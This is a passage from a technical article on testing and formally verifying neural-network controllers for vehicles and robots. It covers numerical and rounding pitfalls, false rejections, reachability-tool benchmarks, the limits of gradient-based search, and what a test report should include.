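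Testers can check for numerical errors by repeating the run with a smaller time step, as Prebet and colleagues did for crashes that occurred even under full braking. The verification tool CORA provides a more rigorous check. It searches for violations with ordinary simulations, then recomputes a failing run with sets of states that are certain to contain the true motion. If these sets also violate the requirement, the failure is not a numerical error.

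Rounding an input when saving it can make it invalid. In one of the competition's engine problems, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO found inputs just under this limit, but rounding in the results file changed them to exactly 61.2, so the organisers' checking program rejected them. Saving double-precision numbers with 17 significant digits avoids the problem.

The organisers check every submission they can by running the reported input through their own copy of the model. They check that the input is within its limits and that the new result matches the reported one. For two of the engine requirements, including the one with the rounded inputs, Part-X reported violations in all ten searches, and the checking program confirmed none of them. Khandait and colleagues plan to look for errors in the checking program too, so such a disagreement does not show whether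 the submission or the checking program is wrong.

A simulated crash can be numerically correct and still be an unfair test if the vehicle's brakes and steering could not have handled the situation. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call this a false rejection, and argue that most methods based on critical scenarios generate such situations because they ignore the vehicle's limits. Repeating the run with the best known emergency manoeuvre removes many of these cases. The opposite error is false acceptance. A large positive safety margin may mean only that the test was easy. For example, if a car approaches a green light and can pass at its current speed, a safe run does not show whether it would have stopped for a red one.

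The final check is to repeat the failure on the real machine, at first in a safe form, such as with a soft obstacle on a closed track. The tester cannot reproduce a simulated start exactly. If a crash occurs only within a band of 0.002 m/s, and the real car's speed is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 m/s of the target, each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting the band. In that case, a replay without a crash does not refute the counterexample. Simulating a few hundred starts around the original one shows in advance how wide the failing region is. If the region is wide and the real machine still does not fail, the simulator is probably wrong, and the tester should correct it before searching again.

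### What a proof adds

Verification covers the inputs that no search has tried. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that industry widely uses sampling because it scales to large systems, although it gives no formal guarantee. Reachability analysis can give one. It starts from a set of states and computes a set certain to contain every command the network could give, then a set certain to contain every possible next state. It repeats this for each step. If none of the sets of states contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe over those steps.

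Search and verification approach the same number from opposite sides. Let $\rho^*$ be the lowest safety margin over all permitted inputs, $\rho_{\text{best}}$ the lowest that a search has found, and $\underline{\rho}$ a lower bound from a verification tool. Then

$$\underline{\rho} \;\le\; \rho^* \;\le\; \rho_{\text{best}}$$

If the lower bound $\underline{\rho}$ is positive, the controller is safe for these inputs, and if the best search result $\rho_{\text{best}}$ is negative, it is not. If $\underline{\rho}$ is −3 m and $\rho_{\text{best}}$ is +1.2 m, we can't tell whether it is safe. For this reason, the verification program alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, has three possible results: verified, falsified and unknown. A better search can lower $\rho_{\text{best}}$, but raising $\underline{\rho}$ requires a better proof method.

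Sasaki and colleagues ran several verification tools on the same hardware. The table gives the time in seconds for successful proofs:

| Controlled system | State variables | Length of run | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67 | 825 |
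| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

These proofs cover much more than any simulation, but often only for a narrow range of starting conditions. In the cruise-control problem, the controlled car's initial speed varies only from 30 to 30.2 m/s. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor requirement only after its user shrank the range of each of six starting quantities to a hundredth of its original size, leaving $10^{-12}$ of the original volume.

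Problems with few state variables can also be hard. The docking spacecraft has only four and moves simply, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of its distance from the target. No tool has solved this problem. Long runs with frequent commands are also difficult, because each step adds some overestimation to the computed sets. If this widens the sets by 2 per cent per step, they are 2.7 times too wide after 50 steps and about 20,000 times too wide after 500. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds, with a command every 0.02 seconds, takes 500 steps. CORA proved the requirement for this cart-pole system only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the original ones.

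All the neural controllers in this competition have at most a thousand neurons. Cameras make verification much harder. Akinwande and colleagues' experiments with the image-based braking controller took 120 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor and still left more than a quarter of the cells undecided. Because a generator network replaces the camera, even a successful proof applies to the generated images and not directly to real ones.

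Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, deal with cameras differently, by assuming that the estimated state is within a fixed distance of the true one and computing the lowest safety margin over all such errors. For simple controllers the calculation can be exact, and it also gives the worst sequence of errors, which serves as a counterexample. For neural controllers they compute a lower bound on the margin instead. The guarantee no longer holds if the camera system makes a larger error than assumed. A swarm can look for such errors by searching over light, weather and position for the images that cause the largest ones.

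### Relying on a gradient attack alone

When a tester has access to derivatives, the main argument for using projected gradient descent (PGD) alone is speed. One gradient covers thousands of variables, and PGD found every known violation in the sentence-classification networks of VNN-COMP 2026. If a proof follows the search, as in the training loop with dReal, a missed failure only adds time.

Without a proof that a controller is safe, relying only on projected gradient descent (PGD) to test it is risky. PGD can stall where the gradient is zero or in a local minimum near its starting point, and gradient search alone found no violation on the steam condenser. Developers also often train controllers against PGD, and testing those controllers with PGD alone mostly repeats the training.

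Adding a swarm to PGD helps only if the swarm finds failures that PGD misses. Suppose each method misses 20 per cent of failures. Together they miss 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. Both methods move towards lower margins, so both would probably miss the braking fault at 8 m/s. For failures that lower margins do not lead to, random sampling or a proof is a better addition than a second margin-based search.

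### What a test report should state

A test report should allow another tester to repeat the search and judge a failure to find unsafe inputs. The ARCH-COMP rules are a good model. Participants run every search ten times and submit the starting state and full input signal of each result. The competition report gives the number of successful searches and the mean and median number of simulations they needed.

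The competition also shows why budget details matter. The usual limit was 1,500 simulations per search, but the tool CRLFal used at most 100. FlexiFal's developers chose some of its settings by trial and error for each problem, which can use many simulations before the official search begins. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote an additional score by hand to guide the search. This is legitimate but requires more knowledge than black-box access provides.

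For the braking car, the main entries of a report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Input set | Initial speed 5–25 m/s and gap 10–100 m, without starts from which full braking would fail; dry road, one stationary obstacle |
| Score | Smallest gap during the run, in metres; the simulation continues after contact |
| Budget | Ten searches of 5,000 simulations, plus 2,000 simulations to choose the settings |
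| Settings and seeds | 50 particles, $w = 0.73$, $c_1 = c_2 = 1.5$, stray particles moved to the limit; all ten random seeds |
| Baselines | 50,000 random simulations, the corners of the input set, and CMA-ES with the same budget as the swarm |
| Access | Inputs and margins only; no network weights or derivatives |
| Sensitivity | Success rate for each planted failure |
| Versions | Controller, simulator and time step |

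The corners of the starting region, where every variable is at its upper or lower limit, belong among the baselines because checking them takes few simulations. In the 2026 verification competition, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both showed that a double-pendulum controller fails when every variable starts at its upper limit. Four variables give only 16 corners, so finding this failure with a swarm after thousands of simulations is a weak result.

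The test report should list every failure, not just the worst one, and group those with the same apparent cause. Each entry needs the exact input, the margin, and the results of all repeated runs. If the controller or simulator is random, the tester should state how many repetitions failed, since a crash in 3 of 20 runs needs different follow-up from a crash in all 20. The list should also include rejected counterexamples and the reasons for rejecting them, because a crash that a tester dismisses as a simulator error may turn out to be real once someone corrects the simulator.
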